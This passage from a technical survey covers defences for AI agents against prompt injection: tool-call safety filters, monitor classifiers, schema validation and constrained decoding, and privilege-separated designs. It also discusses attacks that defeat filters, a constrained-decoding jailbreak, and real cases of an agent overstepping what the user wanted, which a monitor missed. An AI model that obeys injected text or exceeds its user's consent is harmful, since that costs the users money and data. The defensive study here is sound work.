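| ATBench | 1,000 | 497 | 36.3 | 39.8 | 61.3 | 58.7 |
| ASSEBench | 2,293 | 1,215 | 45.1 | 61.7 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 1,298 | 534 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 49.3 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 2,075 | 369 | 45.9 | 54.8 | 41.5 | 56.2 |
| Average | | | 40.8 | 51.8 | 61.1 | 65.7 |

A filter that labeled every AgentDojo run safe would score 45.1, so Qwen3Guard added almost nothing on that benchmark. Part of the problem is that its threshold was set for chat. Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised Qwen3Guard's average on the test runs from 38.4 to 54.4.

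TACIT averaged 86.2 across six benchmarks, against 62.3 for AgentDoG, when its training included other runs from the same benchmarks. Most of that lead disappeared on benchmarks not included in its training. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same language model on the same runs reached about 84, so relevant training data seems to matter more than reading internal vectors. TACIT has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 40 milliseconds per run compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard, because it doesn't have to write out a verdict.

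### ToolSafe

A filter can also learn from individual tool calls. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a filter called TS-Guard to judge each call before it runs, given the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. It writes a short analysis and then gives three verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. In training, the model earned a reward of

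$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3)$$

where each $e$ is 1 if the corresponding verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Mou and colleagues compared TS-Guard with other filters on steps from AgentHarm's malicious requests, AgentDojo's injection cases and Agent Security Bench (ASB), which includes injection and harmful tools. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their reported accuracy and detection rates.

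| Filter | Unsafe steps caught, AgentHarm | Unsafe steps caught, ASB | Unsafe steps caught, AgentDojo | False alarms, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 15% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96% | 60% | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent | 96% | 52% | 97% | 54% |
| Safiron | 32% | 33% | 56% | 23% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 94% | 89% | 7% |

The two content filters caught most steps that followed from a malicious request but few that followed from an injection. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o and ShieldAgent flagged nearly every unsafe step but also more than half of the safe ones, apparently because hostile text anywhere in the history was enough to trigger a flag. TS-Guard was trained on other parts of ASB, so its 94% there overstates how well it handles unfamiliar data. Its AgentDojo result is better evidence because none of its training data came from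 that benchmark.

Newer general models may no longer need this special training. *StepGuard* reports that GPT-5.4 judged 93.9% of the AgentDojo steps correctly, compared with 91.7% for TS-Guard in Mou and colleagues' test.

What the program does after a flag also affects how many tasks the agent completes. Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard in two set-ups on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. Without a filter, the attacker succeeded in 56.2% of cases and the agent completed 26.9% of the users' tasks. Stopping the run at the first flag cut successful attacks to 1.0%, but also cut completed tasks to 20.8%. Returning TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and letting it continue cut successful attacks to 1.2% and raised completed tasks to 42.8%.

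Attacks also succeeded less often when the filter gave the agent more detailed feedback. On the indirect-injection cases in ASB, attacks on another agent succeeded 86.5% of the time without a filter, 26.0% when the agent received only the filter's safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the whole analysis.

### Revising a flagged call

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) extends this with a system called TRIAD. Its filter can let the call run, refuse the task, or tell the agent to revise its plan. A revised plan goes back to the filter, up to three times. Revising the plan suits the case of the shop's hostile help page, since the customer should still get a refund.

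Sun and colleagues trained the filter on 5,288 agent runs, with explanations written by GPT-5.4, and compared it with ToolSafe on ASB. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for indirect injection, followed by the share of users' tasks completed under attack.

| Agent's model | No filter | ToolSafe | TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99% / 2% | 10% / 16% | 6% / 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60% / 58% | 3% / 10% | 8% / 75% |
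| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% / 36% | 5% / 10% | 6% / 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% / 70% | Not reported | 11% / 73% |

In Sun and colleagues' tests, agents using ToolSafe completed only 10% to 16% of tasks, whereas Mou and colleagues reported 49% and 58% on ASB's indirect-injection cases. Sun and colleagues used different agents, limited each run to five steps and counted a task only if the agent finished all of it. They also designed the competing system. The difference in results suggests that utility depends heavily on the agent and the program around the filter.

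TRIAD made the four agents refuse more of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm. They refused between 0% and 4% without a filter, and between 12.5% and 19.3% with TRIAD. It also raised the average time per step for Qwen3-32B from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds. The gain in completed tasks was small for GPT-5.1, which already performed fairly well without TRIAD. Both ToolSafe and TRIAD were tested only against fixed attacks.

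### Open filters on retrieved text and tool calls

Many developers will use a ready-made filter instead of training one. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, tested ten open models for detecting injected text in emails and tables. Some flagged almost nothing, and three flagged every attack but also more than half of the harmless text. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables, so a filter's score on one kind of document is a poor guide to its score on another.

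Only PIGuard did well on both, catching 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% in tables. Mozilla.ai concluded that it "performed admirably". However, its precision of 0.79 on emails implies that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless examples, and the figures for tables imply the same. A shop that held back every flagged help page would find that rate too high. The harmless examples were chat prompts, though, so the rate for ordinary emails and tables could be quite different.

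Mozilla.ai also used two general-purpose judge models to check whether tool calls were correct. This is a basic test, since many of the faulty calls had missing arguments or used the wrong tool. GLIDER caught 32% of the faulty calls. FlowJudge caught 4%, or 52% when the prompt included examples, but its verdicts agreed between runs only slightly more than chance would predict. It gave one correct call different scores in three runs, each with a contradictory or mistaken explanation.

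In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) used a small filter from IBM's Granite Guardian family for four checks on 172 ordinary requests and on attacked versions of them.

| What the filter checked | False alarms on ordinary requests |
|---|---|
| Whether the user's request contained an attack | 0% |
| Whether the tool call suited the request | 11–13% |
| Whether a tool's code or description contained an attack | 22% |
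| Whether the available tools suited the request | 47% |

The check on the user's request also caught every direct attack, but none of the attacks hidden in tool descriptions. The filter was most reliable on ordinary prose and much less reliable on tool definitions and calls, perhaps because its training text was mostly prose. Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet a viable guard for such agents. Their conclusion is fair for a filter of this size, but Jing and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-27B suggest that larger models can do much better.

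Filters for robots show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked the robot's instructions and surroundings, and on 18.4% when it checked the detailed plan. The rate may be higher for plans because verbs for physical actions can sound dangerous out of context.

### Classifiers that Anthropic runs in its products

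*How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports Anthropic's tests of a classifier that approves actions in Claude Code. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders the blocked calls with written reasoning. The tests used 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff and 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overstepping calls missed |
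|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness, and Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's prompt that fixes it without doing more harm than good.

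The classifier reads only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's words so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and removes tool results because they may contain injected text. The classifier therefore loses some useful context. In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding tool outputs cut missed actions from 9% to 2% when the request stated the scope.

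Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. In the study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because their own projects were not at risk. But in normal use people approve 97% of approval requests, which suggests that many do so out of habit.

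These commands were plainly dangerous, unlike most actions Claude Code's checker missed in Yang and colleagues' study. A filter can therefore do well on both of Anthropic's measures and still approve many actions that break an unstated rule.

False alarms can be much rarer when a filter targets only a narrow kind of harmful content. Anthropic's latest filter against chat jailbreaks refuses 0.05% of production traffic (Cunningham et al., 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Its predecessor refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and increased computation by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

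### False alarms over a long run

An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one run, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes another filter for agents, counts a safe run as a false alarm if the filter intervenes at any step. If each check wrongly flags a harmless call with probability $p$, and the checks are independent, the share of legitimate runs with at least one false alarm over $n$ checks is

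$$P(\text{interrupted}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1% and 20 checks, this is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

| False alarms per check | Filter with about this rate | Runs interrupted, 20 checks | Runs interrupted, 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Constitutional Classifiers++, in chat | 1% | 5% |
| 0.4% | Claude Code's classifier | 8% | 33% |
| 1% | Worked example | 18% | 63% |
| 7% | TS-Guard on AgentDojo | 77% | Over 99% |

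The independence assumption is probably wrong. A filter that flags one refund for a "smashed" kettle may well flag every later step in the same conversation, so false alarms would cluster in fewer runs. For 20 checks at 1% each, the share of runs with at least one false alarm could be from 1%, if all the false alarms fell in the same runs, to 20%, if no run had more than one.

Most alarms may also be false even when the filter is good, because unauthorised calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 is unauthorised, a filter that catches 83% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest would raise about 480 alarms in 100,000 calls. Only 83 of them would be real. With five in six alarms false, staff who reviewed them all might soon start approving flagged calls out of habit, like the users of Claude Code.

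The effect of an interruption depends on what the program does next. Claude Code returns a blocked call to the agent with the reason, and the agent usually finds another way. The program brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The shop could do the same for searches and emails, but there is no other way to issue a refund, so a false alarm on a refund would delay the customer or create work for the staff.

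### The case for imperfect filters

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences, and attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A shop therefore shouldn't rely on a filter alone to stop a determined thief. But most people who try to cheat a shop are less determined, so a cheap filter that stops common attempts may be worth having even if an expert could defeat it.

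Filters can also slow expert attackers considerably. During more than 1,700 hours of attempts against Constitutional Classifiers++, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That result is for chat, where the filter looks for specific dangerous knowledge, and the evidence for agents is more limited. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injection attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. The attackers had developed their attacks against a different model, so these rates measure protection only against attacks not tailored to Codex.

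Filtering is easier when developers can specify exactly what must not be disclosed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine defences for a model that held secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery, with no leaks in 15,000 attempts. The shop could similarly check outgoing emails for other customers' addresses, which it has on file.

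Filters also produce a log of flagged calls, which can show that one help page keeps triggering alarms or that one customer has tried the same trick 40 times, even if the filter missed the attempt that worked. The log should separate real denials from checks that crashed or gave an unreadable answer. In Jing and colleagues' run, 58 of the 80 blocks came from such failed checks, and without that separation they would have looked like good judgement.

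## What schema validation guarantees about a tool call

Schema validation checks that structured data has the declared fields, types and permitted values. Most pipelines already run this check in ordinary code, because a program can't carry out a tool call without the arguments that the tool expects. The check is fast and always gives the same result for the same call, and a hostile comment on a help page can't change that result. But a call that passes can still send the wrong amount to the wrong person.

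### The refund schema

Tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format made up of named fields and their values. Suppose the shop's refund tool has this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["damaged", "not received", "changed mind"]
    },
    "amount_cents": {
      "type": "integer",
      "minimum": 1,
      "maximum": 10000
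    },
    "note": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["reason", "amount_cents", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word "enum" introduces a fixed list of permitted values. The amount is in cents, so the kettle's €38 is 3800 and the €100 limit is 10000. There is no order number because the shop's own code supplies it.

| Field | What the schema rules out | What can still pass |
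|---|---|---|
| Reason | Any text except the three listed reasons | "damaged" for a kettle that arrived intact |
| Amount | Text, fractions, zero, negative numbers and anything above €100 | 9900 for a kettle that cost €38 |
| Note | Anything that isn't text | An insult, or another customer's address |

The last two lines of the schema require all three fields and forbid any others. A schema that forbids undeclared fields is called closed.

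The schema allows 30,000 combinations of reason and amount, but usually only one is right for a given order. Neither field can hold a sentence, and some separated designs use such narrow types to block injected text. The note can hold almost any text, so it needs a content filter as much as an email does.

### Checking afterwards or constraining as the model writes

After the model writes a call, a program can validate it by parsing the text and comparing the result with the schema. If either step fails, the program stops or prompts the model to try again. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* recommends a validation library, possibly with retries, for developers using the company's older "JSON mode", which produces valid JSON but doesn't ensure that it fits a particular schema.

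Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid call. In the method that OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes, the provider converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. After each token, software works out which tokens could come next in a valid output and blocks the rest. For example, once the model has written the name of the amount field and a colon, it can write a digit but not a letter.

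If $p_t(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$ at step $t$, and $V_t$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

$$q_t(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_t(v)}{\sum_{w \in V_t} p_t(w)} & \text{if } v \in V_t \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each permitted token's probability is divided by the total probability of all permitted tokens, and every other token gets zero. Suppose the model gives "damaged" 30%, "changed" 10%, and the remaining 60% to words that the schema forbids, such as "cracked". "Damaged" then rises to 75% and "changed" to 25%.

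In this case the result is sensible, but the rule looks only one token ahead. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that it can give different results from choosing among the complete valid answers in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose that, without a schema, the model would give the reason as "not as described" 54% of the time, "damaged" 40% and "not received" 6%. The schema permits "not" as the first word because "not received" is a valid answer, so the model writes "not" 60% of the time and must then continue with "received". In 60% of runs, the shop would therefore record that the kettle never arrived. Choosing among the complete valid answers would produce that record in only 13% of runs.

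*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures this kind of distortion. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of $Z_t$, the distortion at that step is $-\log_2 Z_t$ bits, and the total distortion is the sum over all steps. A probability of 50% gives one bit of distortion, and 1% gives 6.6 bits. The distortion is low when the model was already likely to write a valid answer, and high when it was more likely to reply in prose. Field names also affect the output. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) treats them as a channel for instructions, so "amount_cents" is a safer name than "amount" for a model that might otherwise write 38 for a $38 refund and refund 38 cents.

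Providers don't always enforce the whole schema. According to *Structured outputs*, Anthropic supports only part of the JSON Schema language, and its Python toolkit also validates the finished response. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values, but not for fine-tuned models. A shop using a fine-tuned OpenAI model would therefore have to enforce the €100 limit in its own code, which is the better place for it anyway.

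### Form, type and range

If $L(S)$ is the set of all outputs that fit the schema $S$, constrained decoding guarantees that a completed output $x$ satisfies

$$x \in L(S)$$

Schema validation guarantees that the output has the declared form and that its values have the declared types and fall within the declared ranges and lists. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this guarantee concerns the decoding procedure, not whether the output ever finishes or is semantically correct. The guarantee also depends on the software enforcing the grammar exactly.

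The word "completed" matters because a response can reach its length limit halfway through a field. Refusals are another exception. Anthropic lets a refusal override the schema and returns it with the same status code as a successful response, so a program that checks only for error codes could mistake a refusal for a refund call. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. The shop's program should check why the model stopped before it reads any arguments.

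A call that passes schema validation may still be false, unauthorised or harmful, because validation doesn't check whether the kettle was broken or who bought it. In Li and Zhao's notation, $x \in L(S)$ does not imply $\mathrm{auth}(x) \subseteq A$.

A schema can make a false answer more likely. OpenAI requires every field in a strict schema to be present, and warns that the model may make up values if the input is unrelated to the schema. A developer can reduce this risk by allowing a field to be null for a missing value and telling the model when to use null.

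### The Structured Output Benchmark

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often models put wrong values into valid structures. In April 2026 they gave 21 models 5,000 questions about encyclopaedia text, 209 about scanned documents and 115 about meetings. Each question came with a schema and the relevant material, which the models always received as text. The main score is the share of fields that exactly match the right answer. If $G$ is the set of fields in the right answer $g$, and $x$ is the model's answer, then

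$$\text{value accuracy} = \frac{|\{k \in G : x_k = g_k\}|}{|G|}$$

An answer that fails the schema scores zero. All 21 models produced valid JSON that matched the schema more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

| Model | Answers that fit the schema | Correct values | Entirely correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
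| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 79.6% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 36.2% |

The last column leaves out the meetings, where almost no answer was entirely correct. These averages give more weight to complex schemas, and the encyclopaedia questions dominate them. On the meetings alone, the best model got 23.7% of the values right. One team discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the target age as 25 to 35. The answer has the right form and looks plausible, so only someone who checked the transcript would notice the mistake.

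Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. A model that writes "United States" where the answer is "American" gets no credit for that field, and a list in the wrong order can lose every point. When scoring gave partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 reached 86.9%. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. The shop's task is easier because the kettle's price is in a single order record. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that valid output can be wrong than that a refund assistant would get a fifth of its amounts wrong.

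In the main test, the schema was only in the prompt. Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting questions for three models with the provider also enforcing the schema.

| Model | Fits schema, prompt only | Fits schema, enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
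| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcing the schema barely changed the share of correct values. It also left between 4% and 19% of answers invalid, although constrained decoding should make every completed output valid. Some answers may have been cut off at the 2,048-token limit, but Singh and colleagues don't explain why answers were invalid. The shop should therefore validate each finished call even if its provider promises to enforce the schema.

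### Errors that constraints fix

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, September 2026) looked more closely at which errors constrained decoding can fix. The study tested five small open models, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constraints, and on all 14 with them.

Content scores also rose, although not always to 100%. The table uses results from XGrammar, the faster of the two constraint programs in the study.

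| Model | Content score, no constraint | Content score, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On one task, two models copied prices from a receipt correctly but wrote them as text ("4.98") instead of numbers (4.98). Constrained decoding eliminated this error by preventing the models from generating the quotation mark.

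Another task required two tool calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest Qwen model made only the search call, with or without constraints. The schema allowed this because its minimum was one call. A stricter schema could have required both calls, but only if the developer had known in advance that the request needed them. The smallest Llama model made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was the numbers 1 to 5 with nothing after them. The score for tool calls checked only that the arguments were present, not that they made sense.

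With only 14 tasks, each is worth seven percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little. The kinds of error are more informative. A constraint can fix the type of an otherwise correct value, but it can't supply a step the model left out.

### Errors that constraints cause

Enforcing a schema during decoding can also introduce mistakes. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small and fairly old model, 200 requests to schedule a meeting. The prompt always described the tool call, and in one of two conditions constrained decoding also enforced its schema. Every call in both conditions was valid, but the share with the right date, time, length, attendee and topic fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it.

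Of the 104 wrong calls under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the length of the meeting. In one, a request for 30 minutes became a booking for 180. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, so 180 passed. A maximum of 120 would have caught this error, just as the shop's limit would catch a refund of €180 for the kettle, but neither limit would catch a wrong value within it.

Ray calls the loss of accuracy a constraint tax, and counts it as zero if the constraint helps:

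$$\text{tax} = \max(0,\ \text{accuracy without constraint} - \text{accuracy with constraint})$$

For the meetings, the tax was 43.5 percentage points. Ray also ran a broader test on three small models, giving each 1,000 puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar skills.

| Result on the puzzles | Format requested in the prompt | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, whatever the format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
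| Right answer in a usable format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Fits the schema but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement reduced the share of usable right answers by only one percentage point, because many of the other right answers had come in a format that a program couldn't use. It had a larger effect on how outputs failed. Without enforcement, 38.5% of the outputs failed the schema, which a program would have detected. With enforcement, almost every failure passed the schema and looked like a success. This matters a great deal for refunds, because the shop can retry a malformed call but loses money on a well-formed wrong one.

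Chavan's results look more favourable to constraints, partly because the models in that study had format errors to fix, whereas the model in the meeting test was already writing valid calls. The scoring also differed, since a 180-minute booking would have lost no marks under Chavan's rule for tool calls because the argument was present.

Letting the model work out the answer before putting it into the required format seems to avoid much of the loss of accuracy. In a smaller test with four models, this raised the share of right answers from 26.8% to 40.7%, while adding a reasoning field to the schema instead raised it to 36.5%. The shop could use its note for reasoning by placing it before the amount, since OpenAI's models fill in fields in the order of the schema. None of Ray's models had more than 3 billion parameters, and one became more accurate under constraints, so the size of the loss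 in a large current model is unknown. A developer can measure it by running the same requests with and without enforcement.

### GuardianAgentBench

Schema validation checks one call at a time, but an agent can go wrong through a series of valid calls. For example, the shop's assistant might issue a refund without first looking up the order. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests checks that also look for this kind of mistake. The benchmark compares the agent's calls with the sequence the task requires, using 580 scenarios in six areas, including customer service and finance.

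Claude Opus 4.5, running in a common agent toolkit, failed 151 of the scenarios. Its mistakes divided as follows:

| Mistake | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Left out a required call | 45.8% |
| Repeated an unsuitable call | 22.3% |
| Wrong or missing arguments | 15.4% |
| Wrong tool | 15.3% |
| Wrong order | 1.2% |

Even perfect argument checking could have addressed only about one in seven failures, and schema validation would have missed any incorrect argument of the right type.

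Naik and colleagues added three checks before each call. The first compares the arguments with the schema and the conversation, the second detects required tools the agent has skipped, and the third detects irrelevant or redundant calls. Together, they can let the call run, block it, or return a correction, such as a note that the customer's ID is missing. The agent then revises its plan and tries again. After two failed retries, the program blocks the call and alerts a person.

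With these checks, Opus succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed before. The checks wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 it had passed, so its total rose from 429 to 457. Across six models, the checks raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points and helped every model more than safety instructions in the system prompt did. As with the feedback from TS-Guard, telling the agent what is wrong lets it finish a task that a plain block would have ended.

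A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out all three checks that Naik and colleagues describe as rule-based, so the checks lack the consistency of rules in ordinary code. The same model also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, so the checks may have fit the judge's criteria unusually well. However, the judge agreed with human reviewers in 56 of 60 cases. Naik and colleagues don't report how much each check contributed or how well the three worked against injection.

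Some of these checks don't need a model. The shop's program can block the refund tool until the assistant has looked up the order, and can compare the refund amount with the price in the record. Developers can write such rules by hand, or derive some of them from the tools' schemas.

### Room to decline, and one reading of each call

Zhang, Lu and Li (June 2026) found in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that constraining a model's output can also weaken its refusals. Their remedy is to extend refusal training to constrained output, so that the model still learns to refuse in words where the format allows it and otherwise learns to prefer harmless content that fits the format. In their tests, the trained models produced harmful output less often under constraints than the original models had without them, with little loss on ordinary programming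 tasks.

Most developers can't retrain their provider's model, but they can write schemas that let it decline a request. The refund schema above doesn't, because every valid call gives a reason and pays at least one cent. The shop could add "needs review" to the list of reasons, let the amount be null, and have its program pass such cases to a member of staff. It should also let the model answer in words instead of requiring a tool call. The extra reason would help honest customers too, since it would cover complaints that fit none of the others. The shop should also rename "not received" as "missing", so that a model that starts to write "not as described" can't be forced into "not received".

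*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, November 2026) showed that a call can pass strict validation and still be unsafe if the program that checks it and the program that executes it read it differently. The remedy is for the pipeline to parse the call once, keep only the fields in a closed, approved schema, and give the same result to the check and the tool. If the approved call has to cross a network, the checking program seals it with a secret key so that the receiving program can detect any change.

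None of 7,412 hostile test inputs got past this design, and it blocked none of 1,120 legitimate calls. The payment system would receive the same amount that the shop's rules approved. But the design doesn't check types, so the shop would still need ordinary validation, and it would pass on a €99 refund for a €38 kettle if the check had approved one. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also advise developers who don't yet have a shared parse to log the call the tool received beside the one the check approved, so that staff can at least find any difference afterwards.

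## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A schema limits the form of a refund call, but a model that has read a help page where strangers can comment still decides whether to make the call. In several research designs, one part of the pipeline reads untrusted text, a separate part chooses which tools to call, and ordinary code restricts what passes between them.

### Two models and a controller

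*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) splits the assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted text, mainly the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools and stores their results as variables, and the privileged model receives only the variables' names.

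Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to email them a summary of the page on damaged goods.

1. The privileged model calls the search tool. The controller fetches the page and stores it as `page_1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `page_1`. The controller gives the page to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `summary_1`.
3. The privileged model calls the email tool with `summary_1` as the body. The controller inserts the real text and sends the email.

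A hostile comment on the page could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the privileged model issue a refund, because that model never receives the comment.

But the privileged model doesn't receive the shop's rules either, if they are on the same page. When a customer asks for a refund, it can't find out whether to ask for a photograph first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a precise account of which tasks this rules out. Let $D$ be all the data that the tools might return, and let $S_t(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete task $t$ when the data is $d$. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every case:

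$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S_t(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Emailing the summary is data-independent because the same three steps work whatever the page contains. The right next step for the refund depends on the rule, so that task is data-dependent.

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| What the task needs | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Total |
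|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass results along unread | 19 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| Have a quarantined model process the results | 19 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 51 |
| Choose the next action from the results | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

The strict two-model pattern can't do the 20 tasks in the last row, however good the models are. These 20 make up over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" in the article that introduced it. It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Willison allowed one exception to the strict rule, for when the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on.

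### Numbers and fixed choices

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) describe a design in which the quarantined model can send the privileged model only four types of data: integers, floating-point numbers, booleans (true or false), and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. It can't send free text. Constrained decoding enforces the types, and the developer caps the length of any list because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

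For the shop, the quarantined model could read the help page and return one boolean for whether a refund needs a photograph and one integer for the number of days allowed. The privileged model could then apply the rule without reading the page.

Jacob and colleagues tested the design on three agents, one of which buys products from a simulated online store. An ordinary agent reads the customer reviews on each product page, so a hostile review can steer it away from the product. In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, along with the rest of the product page.

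Each review can therefore produce only $11 \times 11 = 121$ different results, and none of them is an instruction. The median also limits the effect of a single bad score. If four honest reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 9 and 9, and hostile text makes the quarantined model score a fifth review 0, the median falls only from 8.5 to 8.

The second agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots from a fixed calendar grid. The meeting description is passed separately as a variable that the privileged model can't read.

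The third agent fixes software bugs, and its types are much more restrictive. A bug report is mostly prose, but the privileged model receives only a bug category, an estimate of the size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that hasn't read the report writes three possible plans from this information. A judge that has read the report picks one and can return only the plan's number.

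| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Protection caused no measurable loss of performance in the first two cases, where a few numbers or time slots hold nearly everything the agent needs. With protection, the bug-fixing agent solved 81 of 180 bugs instead of 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of natural language in real bug reports, and argue that the 45% success rate is still close to the 48% that Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved on a similar test without protection. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, so a developer choosing today would probably give more weight to the 42 lost fixes than to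 that comparison.

These tests used a fixed set of attacks, but that matters less for the zero attack success rates than it would for a filter's score. The privileged model receives no text from the attacker, so better wording wouldn't help. The guarantee depends on the developer choosing suitable types, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable trial and error on a separate set of bugs to find types that worked.

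### CaMeL

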